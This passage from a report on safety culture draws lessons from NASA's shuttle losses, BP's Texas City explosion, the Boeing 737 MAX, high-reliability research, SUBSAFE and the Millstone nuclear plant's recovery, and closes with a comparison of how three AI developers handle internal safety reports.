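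Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell whether it had damaged the wing. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team studying the strike, wanted a better view of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. On 21 January he emailed his managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

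The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced what happened to this request and two similar ones. Other managers had already asked the US military to start planning for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called several colleagues to find out who had a "requirement" for them, and each said he did not. She never asked Rocha's team, which was analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

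The engineers then learned that they would need to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, which meant showing how serious the damage was before they could see the wing. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his managers of the instruction on NASA's safety posters to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it out and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague from another department offered to pursue the request, but Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse again unless he had definitive data.

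Without pictures, the team used a computer model on a piece of debris about 400 times larger than the standard in its database. The model at first predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles, but the engineers judged that the real damage would be shallower. They concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, and stressed how uncertain it was. Their briefing on 24 January was so crowded that some people had to stand in the hallway. An hour later, a manager summarised it for Ham's meeting without showing its charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion moved quickly to whether NASA would have to replace some tiles after landing, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

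Rocha came to accept the analysis, and two days later he reported that the last case his team had studied was safe too. Ham's managers therefore turned down a request for information that might have led the engineers to predict a disaster, rather than overruling a prediction the engineers had already made. The Board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to an account in Spaceflight Now.

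On 1 February, hot gas entered the hole in the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. NASA later judged that rushing another shuttle, Atlantis, into orbit to rescue them would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known about the damage within the first week of the flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. It cited, among other causes, years of tight budgets, pressure to meet schedules, and barriers that kept safety information from reaching the right people. NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but investigators found that this "did not reflect reality". NASA's safety offices still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, as they had before the Challenger accident.

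### Texas City and the falling injury rate

Accidents at the Texas City refinery had killed 23 workers in the 30 years before 2005. In late 2004 Don Parus, who ran the refinery for BP, showed his supervisors photographs of the dead and a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". He also hired consultants, who reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day.

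BP's refining executives had meanwhile challenged their refineries to cut the next year's budgets by 25 per cent. Parus told them the cut was too deep and asked them to restore money for safety and maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report, he won back less than half of the cut.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery pumped far too much flammable liquid into a tower. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed and gushed from a vent stack that the refinery's owners had passed up several chances to replace with a safer flare system. The resulting explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 other people. The Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had weakened the refinery's protection against major accidents.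 It did not suggest that restoring the whole budget would have prevented this one, since some of the faults were years old.

BP's executives had been watching the personal injury rate, which looked reassuring because it had been improving. This rate mostly counts everyday accidents such as falls and cuts, and it was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme in 2003 and 2004. But handrails that prevent falls don't stop a tower from overflowing. Preventing explosions and large leaks is a separate discipline, called process safety, which depends on things such as working gauges and sound pipes.

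A site's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major accident rises. Suppose a refinery has 30 minor injuries a year and a 1-in-50 annual chance of a major explosion. Its managers buy better gloves and handrails, which halve the injuries, but they postpone maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion to 1 in 25. There is still a 96 per cent chance that the year will pass without an explosion, so the managers will probably report their best safety figures ever, even though their workers are in more danger than before.

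At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. When the panel compared what managers told it with a survey of the workforce, it found that managers generally viewed process safety more favourably than the operators and maintenance workers closest to the equipment. The gap varied by refinery. Workers at Cherry Point described an open and trusting environment, while the answers from Texas City and Toledo were much worse.

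The survey came after the explosion, so workers at Texas City probably gave more negative answers than they would have in 2004. The explosion can't have affected workers at Toledo as directly, since they were more than a thousand miles away, and the Panel therefore had good reason to think the problem went beyond one site.

BP had the same kind of reassurance before its next major disaster. On 20 April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died.

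### Boeing

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose back down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators.

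In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". A September 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found that this result appeared in Boeing's internal documents for years. Boeing still kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds, and did not give the result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether the design was vulnerable if one sensor failed, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

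*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, blames business pressure for suppressing many of Boeing's safety activities around the 737 MAX's new flight-control software. It reports that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence of safety. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two MAX airliners, which crashed, killing 346 people in total.

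Congress then required the FAA to convene a panel of outside experts on Boeing's safety culture. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people and reported in February 2024 that there was a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's leaders described a thorough commitment to safety, but many employees could not explain how the company's safety procedures applied to them, and some doubted that they could report a concern without retaliation. The experts were not investigating the crashes, so they did not show that the disconnect had caused them. But they found it five years after the crashes, when Boeing had strong reasons to fix it.

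Seven weeks before they reported, a panel the size of a door had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed it to reach some damaged rivets and put it back without four bolts, and nobody had recorded the removal. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. After the blowout, the FAA had capped MAX production at 38 a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The following month a judge granted the US government's request to dismiss the criminal case over the two crashes, though he disagreed with its reasons.

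### How danger came to look normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how organisations get used to warning signs. They gradually accept the signs as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

The shuttle's original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers first found some, they analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly. After that, they treated similar damage as expected. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence in the history of foam strikes, and compared NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger fault. NASA used the reassuring label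 "in-family" for problems it had seen before, including foam strikes, which the shuttle's specifications did not permit.

Past successes made engineers' warnings easier to override. In January 2003, the official reason for continuing to fly despite the foam was partly that it had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. That record didn't rule out a serious risk. If foam had a 2 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle on each launch, 112 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in ten. Challenger's managers had only 24 earlier flights to go on. With a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each, all 24 would still have succeeded more than a third of the time.

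These calculations favor NASA because they treat every flight as an equal test. Engineers can learn very little from a launch on a warm day about how a seal will perform in freezing weather. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on the tanker, whose software had better protection against a faulty sensor.

When the evidence is weak, the decision may depend on who has to prove their case. Boisjoly's data could not prove that the joint would fail at 26°F, and Thiokol could not prove that it would hold. NASA usually required proof that a launch was safe, so that uncertainty would have kept the shuttle on the ground. But Lund felt he had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and under that rule the shuttle could fly. The Board concluded that the burden of proof had also been reversed for Columbia's engineers, because managers required them to show that the foam strike was dangerous. This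 was even harder for them because managers had also refused them the means of finding out.

Schedules help explain why managers shifted the burden. Ham was due to help run the next shuttle launch, about a month away. If foam turned out to be dangerous, NASA's rules required it to solve the problem before that flight, which could have delayed a part of the International Space Station. While Columbia was in orbit, she complained by email that the official reason for flying with foam loss "was lousy then and still is". The Board took this as a sign that her attention had moved from the crew to the next launch. At Boeing and Texas City, the pressure came from money as well as deadlines.

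Like the injury rate, the temperature limit NASA applied to Challenger's booster motors did not measure the relevant danger. The night before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the site, protested that nobody had approved the motor for use below 40°F (4°C). Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours in the cold, but the O-rings would not. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right-hand booster, near the joint that later failed. They did not report it, because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature.

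### Did managers miss the danger or gamble on it?

Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the rules, although she began her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. Formal reviews had approved the seals many times, and engineers often disagreed before a flight. On the night of the teleconference, NASA's managers asked for data, waited for the contractor's recommendation and got it in writing. She attributed the disaster to people conforming to a culture in which flying with a known fault had become ordinary.

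Others think that managers knowingly took a chance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared launching shuttles with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that he might die. NASA's managers had considered one launch at a time, and each decision had seemed correct. The Board also pointed out that NASA had stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it found faults it recognised as dangerous, such as damaged wiring. Managers who cared only about the schedule would not have done so. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice also fits Vaughan's account better.

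But the reversal at Thiokol is harder to explain by culture alone. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". The managers had no new test results. Mason said someone had reminded them of tests in which O-rings still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of them, but according to Mulloy, those tests had been at ordinary temperatures. Mason denied that NASA's reaction had much effect on him, but Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed, which suggests he lost confidence in his judgment more than he knowingly took a risk.

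Vaughan's claim that NASA broke no rules is also disputable. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launching, imposed because of the O-rings, before six flights in a row, and his superiors did not know. A waiver was an official procedure, so this gives Vaughan some support. But Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to report critical problems to him, and NASA had officially classed the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA had earlier played down the joint's worsening problems in briefings to management. A manager who does this may believe that the problem is minor, but he also makes his superiors more likely to believe it.

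Ham's emails suggest that she was somewhere between not seeing the danger and knowingly taking the risk. On 22 January she asked two colleagues whether they could say that no lost foam could ever endanger the shuttle. One replied "NO" and explained how foam might cause a fatal accident. At the meeting two days later, she repeatedly sought confirmation that this strike would mean nothing worse than repairs. Someone who wants a particular answer may stop asking once she hears it, without ever deciding to risk seven people's lives.

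The evidence that a company knowingly put savings ahead of safety is strongest at Boeing. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, a deception that helped Boeing avoid expensive simulator training. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. Even if both men lied, they may have thought they were hiding something inconvenient rather than dangerous. BP executives knew that people had been dying at the Texas City refinery and still asked for budget cuts, but the Baker Panel saw nothing to suggest that anyone at BP had acted in bad faith.

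Vaughan's explanation therefore best fits the years in which NASA came to accept damaged seals and falling foam. It fits less well the last hours before Challenger's launch, when a customer's displeasure helped lead the contractor to drop its objection and recommend launching, and it fits Boeing's dealings with the FAA worst. The distinction matters for prevention because the threat of prosecution might deter a manager who knows he is gambling, but it would not have stopped one who sincerely believed that the second O-ring would hold.

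## What did those industries change, and did it work?

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that run dangerous technology but have far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would lead anyone to expect. They called these high-reliability organisations. The group watched people at work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at nuclear power plants, whereas most research on accidents starts from one that has already happened.

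### What the Berkeley researchers saw

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) disputed the conclusion of earlier research that most organisations doing complex, hazardous work under time pressure would eventually fail spectacularly. Aircraft carriers were a hard test of that conclusion, since the researchers thought flying from a ship involved more tension between safety and efficiency than any other activity they studied.

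Rochlin and colleagues expected an aircraft carrier, with its steep formal hierarchy, to be run by formal orders, but they found that authority in daily work was surprisingly flexible. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to suspend flying at once if he saw a danger, without asking a superior. A mistaken stop lost the ship some time, and officers might criticise the sailor's judgement later, but they didn't punish him for it. They often congratulated him in public for a correct one.

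Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations cope with surprises, condensed observations like these into five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

| Principle | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one | A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until searchers found it, and his superiors commended him the next day |
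| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust a convenient label | NASA did the opposite when it called foam strikes "in-family" |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watch what is happening now, as well as the plan | Air traffic controllers stand behind a busy colleague to spot conflicts he might miss |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to recover from errors they failed to prevent | A pilot landing on a carrier opens the throttle on touchdown, so that the plane can take off again if its hook misses the wires |
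| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank | A landing signal officer can order any pilot, however senior, to abort a landing |

The managers at Thiokol broke the last principle when they overruled their seal experts the night before Challenger's launch. The principle is easier to follow on a flight deck, where the landing signal officer has seconds to decide, everyone knows in advance that the decision is his, and he sees within moments whether the plane landed safely. A launch decision allows days for argument, several kinds of expert may disagree, and senior people have time to take back control of the decision.

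The Berkeley group chose its organisations because they already had good records, so it is hard to tell which of their habits produced those records. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster every year, whatever they do. After ten years, about 82 of them will have had none, and a visitor to those 82 could easily mistake whatever they had in common for the cause of their good records. Luck is a poor explanation for the record of an aircraft carrier, which lands thousands of planes a year, but carriers had disasters too, including a 1981 crash on the deck of the Nimitz that killed 14 people.

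An army story in *Organizing for Reliability* shows the same difficulty. An inspector asked why one man in a gun drill had nothing to do, and nobody knew until a First World War veteran recognised that the man's job had been to hold the horses, which the army no longer had. Reliable organisations probably keep some useless habits too, and an observer could copy those along with the useful ones. The book also notes that the researchers studied parts of organisations, such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations, that may not have been typical of the rest. Soule, in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, noted that the researchers had not observed carriers' propulsion plants or nuclear maintenance, where he had worked. He used that experience to add to the five principles.

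### Who may stop what, and who pays them

Principles are hard to enforce. Several industries have also adopted specific arrangements that give someone the power to stop work, or at least to warn others without being punished. How well these arrangements work depends partly on whether the person who wants to proceed pays the person who objects.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
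| NASA's technical authorities | Refuse to waive a technical requirement, which sends the dispute up to more senior officials | NASA, outside the project's budget |
| The Navy's SUBSAFE programme | Refuse to certify a submarine as safe to dive | The Navy, through a chain of command separate from the project's |
| Aviation's confidential reports | Warn others, but stop nothing | The Federal Aviation Administration pays, and NASA runs the system |
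| Stop-work authority | Halt a task that looks unsafe | The worker's employer, often a contractor |

After the loss of Columbia, the Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Under such a system, a manager in Lawrence Mulloy's position could not waive a restriction on the boosters for six flights without his superiors' knowledge.

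NASA also has a formal dissent process. People asked to agree to a decision can agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask more senior officials to review it. An unresolved dispute can go up to NASA's Administrator. Rodney Rocha had no such route for his request for pictures of Columbia's wing. But a formal process helps only people who are willing to use it, and Rocha also declined a colleague's offer to pursue the request.

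In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam on part of its fuel tank could still break off. They put their objections in writing but did not appeal the decision to launch, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk to the vehicle, and Discovery flew safely in July. The safe flight doesn't show that he was right, but he knew the objections and the reasons for them when he decided, whereas the officials above Mulloy in 1986 had heard neither.

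The Navy's SUBSAFE programme has a longer record. The submarine Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy created the programme within months and limited its aims to keeping the sea out of a submarine and making sure it can surface if water gets in. For every part that matters to these aims, builders must produce physical evidence, such as a test record for a weld. A part without that evidence does not pass, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. This reverses the burden of proof that Bob Lund felt at Thiokol, where he thought he had to show that the boosters were unsafe.

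The Navy also divides the decision to certify a submarine among three parties, none of which can make it alone. A programme manager manages cost and schedule, but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office audits the evidence.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the SUBSAFE programme had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 in the past 60 years. That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the 16 sank before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were cruder. The programme also can't prevent every kind of accident. It is meant to help a damaged submarine surface and get home, as the San Francisco did in 2005 after hitting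 an undersea mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor.

Aviation's confidential reporting system followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

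The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects such near misses from the whole industry. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Since people choose what to report, the number of reports can't show how often something happens, and Edmondson's error counts could mislead hospitals for the same reason. It is also hard to separate the system's effect on crashes from that of better equipment, such as alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

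Stop-work authority gives every worker the right to halt a task that looks dangerous. US rules have required it on offshore oil platforms and rigs since 2013. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon already had that right in 2010, and NASA told the Columbia investigators that any of its employees could stop an operation, but in both cases nobody used it in time. A worker has to recognise the danger before she can use the right, and it does little to protect her if her employer can quietly replace her on the next job.

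People will report their own mistakes only if they can predict how their employer will respond. The psychologist James Reason did much to spread the idea of a "just culture", in which managers punish recklessness but not honest errors. David Marx, a safety consultant, added a category between the two for people who take a risk without recognising it or because they think it is justified. If a nurse confuses two drugs in similar bottles, the hospital should change the bottles. If she skips a barcode check because the scanner is slow and all her colleagues skip it too, her manager should coach her and replace the scanner. If she comes to work drunk, the hospital can discipline her.

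One common test is whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in that situation. It protects individuals from blame for a bad system. But it also excuses a whole team that has slowly come to accept a danger, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals, and someone still has to correct that team. Employees also have little reason to trust the result if the test is applied by a manager they have just criticised.

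### Millstone

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had an extreme form of that problem. By the early 1990s its engineers were complaining, sometimes publicly, that managers would not listen to their safety concerns, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*. The plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, had spent heavily on the third reactor and expected to have to compete on price. In 1996 Millstone had three reactors, more than 2,000 employees and about 1,000 consultants and contractors.

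The managers had plenty of information about this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, cited a series of the company's own studies in its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996). The studies went back to 1991 and had found much the same faults. Managers lacked accountability, dealt poorly with the problems they identified, and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. Another company study in January 1996 found that many of these faults remained because nobody had carried out the earlier recommendations properly. Meanwhile, the NRC was receiving an average of 42 complaints a year about the plant. It had confirmed many of them and penalised the company, without much effect.

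All three reactors at Millstone had shut down by the end of March 1996, one to refuel and two because of equipment problems. Time magazine put the plant's troubles on its cover that month. In May the NRC published a general policy, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), which said that the agency expected every plant to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In October the NRC went further at Millstone, ordering the company to keep all three reactors shut until it had a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting the people who raised them.

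The company also had to hire outside overseers approved by the NRC. It could not hire anyone who had worked on the activities they would oversee. The overseers had free access to the site. At least every three months, they sent their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften a report before the NRC saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation.

Millstone's owner therefore paid the people who judged it. The overseers, a firm called Little Harbor Consultants, certified under oath that they were financially independent of the company. Their contract also barred them from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, so that they could not hope to win more work by writing flattering reports (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*). The power to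 keep the plant shut belonged to the Commission, not the consultants, and the shutdown was costing the company millions of dollars a day in repairs and replacement electricity.

The company hired Bruce Kenyon in September 1996 to run its nuclear plants. He asked his senior managers to grade one another, and in his third week he fired two of the three vice-presidents and demoted the other. The company later replaced about 40 managers. Callan (1998) reported to the Commission in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* that the company had enlarged the team that investigated employees' concerns from three or four people to about 25. A panel of employees oversaw that team and also had to approve the restart.

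In the summer of 1997 a contracting firm fired two workers for poor performance, with the approval of several layers of Millstone's managers. Both had complained about the quality of work on an important project. Kenyon at first supported the decision because he thought everyone had acted honestly. The head of the employee concerns programme objected at once, Kenyon reversed himself, and the company offered both workers their jobs back. Mike Brothers, the vice-president responsible for improving the working environment, told MIT Sloan Management Review that until then he had not believed anyone would harass a person for raising a safety concern. The company then set up a board of senior managers to review every proposed punishment of a written reprimand or worse.

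Kenyon wanted employees to speak openly, but he did not recognise retaliation when it happened. Brothers admitted that at first he was only "going through the motions". Training might have helped, but an independent person with access to the chief executive overturned the decision within days.

Callan reported how many concerns employees raised inside the company, how many complaints the Commission received, and how many of each investigators had confirmed by April 1998.

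| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Of these, confirmed | 53 | 109 |
| Complaints to the Commission | 71 | 74 |
| Of these, confirmed | 14 | 10 |

The Commission received more complaints about Millstone in 1997 than about any other nuclear site. Callan's staff did not think the reforms had failed, partly because employees were now taking far more of their concerns to the company. The number of concerns had doubled, but the company had confirmed about 55 per cent of them in both years, so the increase was not mainly baseless complaints. However, part of the increase came from a lower threshold for what employees could report, and most of the cases were about pay, promotion or quarrels with supervisors rather than the reactors.

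The company had counted 33 groups of workers where people were reluctant to raise problems or managers could not deal with them, but only nine by March 1998. Callan noted that the company had stopped adding a group to the list if managers caught the problem early, which accounted for some of the fall. Little Harbor's interviews with 239 workers in 1997 and 298 in February 1998 were harder for the company to influence. The consultants rated the plant against 12 signs of a strong safety culture, and in April 1998 they judged the plant good enough to restart.

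The third reactor started up in July 1998, more than two years after it had shut down. In January 1999, Travers recommended ending the outside oversight. Employees had continued to raise concerns, and the Commission was receiving far fewer complaints. Four commissioners agreed, including Diaz (1999) in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*. The chairman, Jackson (1999), voted partly for and partly against in *Chairman Jackson's Comments on SECY-99-010*. NRC (1999) announced on 11 March that it had lifted the order, after nearly two and a half years. Soon afterwards it cited the company for three violations involving retaliation against employees, but did not fine it because the company had since done so much to correct the problem.

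Travers had warned that the new programmes still had "some fragility". Little Harbor returned as a consultant after the company and the Commission agreed to drop the 12-month bar. In July 1999 it found that some areas had improved while others had slipped, and it thought the company had wanted to return to normal a little too soon. Some managers complained of a "reverse chilling effect", in which they hesitated to discipline anyone who might claim retaliation. A later owner, Dominion Energy, told The Day that the employee concerns programme was still running (*Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021), but the company has an interest in saying that it works.

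Millstone is good evidence that employees at a company with a very poor record can become more willing to speak within about two years. We can't tell which measure achieved this, because the company changed its leaders, procedures and staffing at the same time, while the Commission kept the reactors, the company's main source of income, shut down. No one measured whether the reactors became safer as a result. The fullest account of the recovery, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, is not entirely independent, because its first author had served on an advisory team that reported to the owner's board.

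According to the same article, managers found that employees' mistrust often came from doubt that managers would do anything effective, rather than from fear of reprisal, which fits the research on employee silence. A rule against retaliation would not have removed that doubt, but the company greatly increased employees' trust in the programme by promptly reversing the two dismissals.

The Commission's 1996 policy applied to every American plant, but it stated an expectation, not a binding rule. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The company had persuaded the Commission to let it postpone an inspection by several weeks. In 2011 the Commission adopted a broader policy on safety culture, which it defined partly as a commitment to put safety ahead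 of competing goals. The policy lists nine traits, including the freedom to raise concerns. It isn't binding either, unlike the order that Millstone's owner had to satisfy before it could sell electricity from the plant.

### Studies of programmes to improve safety culture

A single recovery may owe a lot to one chief executive or regulator, so studies of many programmes are useful. A large share of these studies come from hospitals, and Sallie Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 of them in *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy* (2013). The hospitals had trained teams to communicate, sent executives to talk to staff on the wards, or combined several measures in one unit. In 29 of the studies, the researchers reported some improvement in safety culture or patient outcomes.

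Weaver and colleagues rated the strength of this evidence as low, because most of the studies compared a hospital before and after its programme but not with a similar hospital that had no programme. Suppose a hospital usually has six serious accidents a year, but has ten one year and starts a safety programme. If it returns to six the following year, the programme will appear to have cut accidents by 40 per cent even if it did nothing. Hospitals where a programme failed may also be less likely to publish the result, which would inflate the success rate.

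Stephanie Veazie and colleagues (2019) reviewed programmes based on high-reliability principles for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The programmes typically trained leaders and staff, tried to build a culture of safety, tracked data and tackled specific dangers to patients. Those that had combined several measures for at least two years were associated with better staff survey results and fewer serious accidents. But only one study, of fair or poor quality, had evaluated each programme, so nobody had tested whether other hospitals could get the same results. Millstone also took roughly two years, with a regulator watching and about 25 people handling concerns.

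Regulators still have to judge whether a company's plan to repair its culture is likely to work. To help the Commission assess such plans, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reviewed social science research on high-reliability organisations, organisational change and programme evaluation. Evidence from hospitals suggests that regulators should be slow to accept improved survey scores as proof that a plan has worked.

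### Accidents that good organisation may not prevent

Some critics think that even an organisation that followed all five principles would eventually have a disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies whose parts both interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. His main example was nuclear power.

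Perrow thought that unexpected interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders exactly and at once, and he thought no organisation could do both. Aircraft carriers are a partial counterexample, since their crews kept a strict hierarchy for routine matters and let authority move to junior experts when events sped up. But Perrow could reply that a flight deck is simpler than a reactor, because people can see most of what goes wrong on it.

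Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining near misses with American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

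The alarm, a safety device, helped cause the danger. Sagan argued that extra safeguards can create unexpected interactions, and that military units often hid their mistakes, so others could not learn from them. He had expected high-reliability theory to explain the record better, but concluded that Perrow's theory did. A defender of high-reliability theory could point out that no American nuclear weapon exploded by accident, and that a person on the spot noticed the mistake and had the confidence to stop the planes. Neither theory predicts how many near misses there should be, so both sides can cite the same events as support.

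Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, objected to treating reliability and safety as the same thing. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, whereas safety depends on how all the parts work together, including the people, the managers and the regulator. Kroll and colleagues, who apply her work to AI, stress that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which vanished in 1999. Its sensors probably registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines, as its designers had specified, while the craft was still about 40 metres above the surface.

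If Leveson is right, letting the most knowledgeable person decide will sometimes fail because nobody knows enough about the whole system. The experts on the lander's legs and those on its software could each have been right about their own part. However safe an employee feels about speaking up, she can't report a danger that becomes visible only when someone puts two teams' work together, so somebody has to have the job of looking for it.

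Kroll and colleagues also draw on her work to argue that the best protection is often to remove the hazard through design, so that fewer people have to notice it in time. If BP had put the contractors' trailers at Texas City farther from the unit, far fewer people, perhaps none, would have died when the operators overfilled the tower.

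## How much of this has reached AI companies, and does it fit them?

Since 2024, employees of frontier developers have gained several places to report dangers they find. The demand for them goes back to that year's "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to report risks both inside and outside the company. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had opened the hotline only two months earlier, and its own compliance team runs it.

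### Reporting inside the company

The three leading developers all accept anonymous reports, but they handle them differently.

| Company | Who receives a report | Can it be anonymous? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The compliance team, directly or through the hotline | Yes | Compliance, which can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
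| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer; staff have had more choice since early 2026 | Yes, through software from an outside firm | The officer or other recipient; the board gets quarterly updates |
| Google DeepMind | A board member, an ethics officer, compliance, legal or personnel staff, or an outside party | Yes | Investigators, who don't need management's approval to begin |

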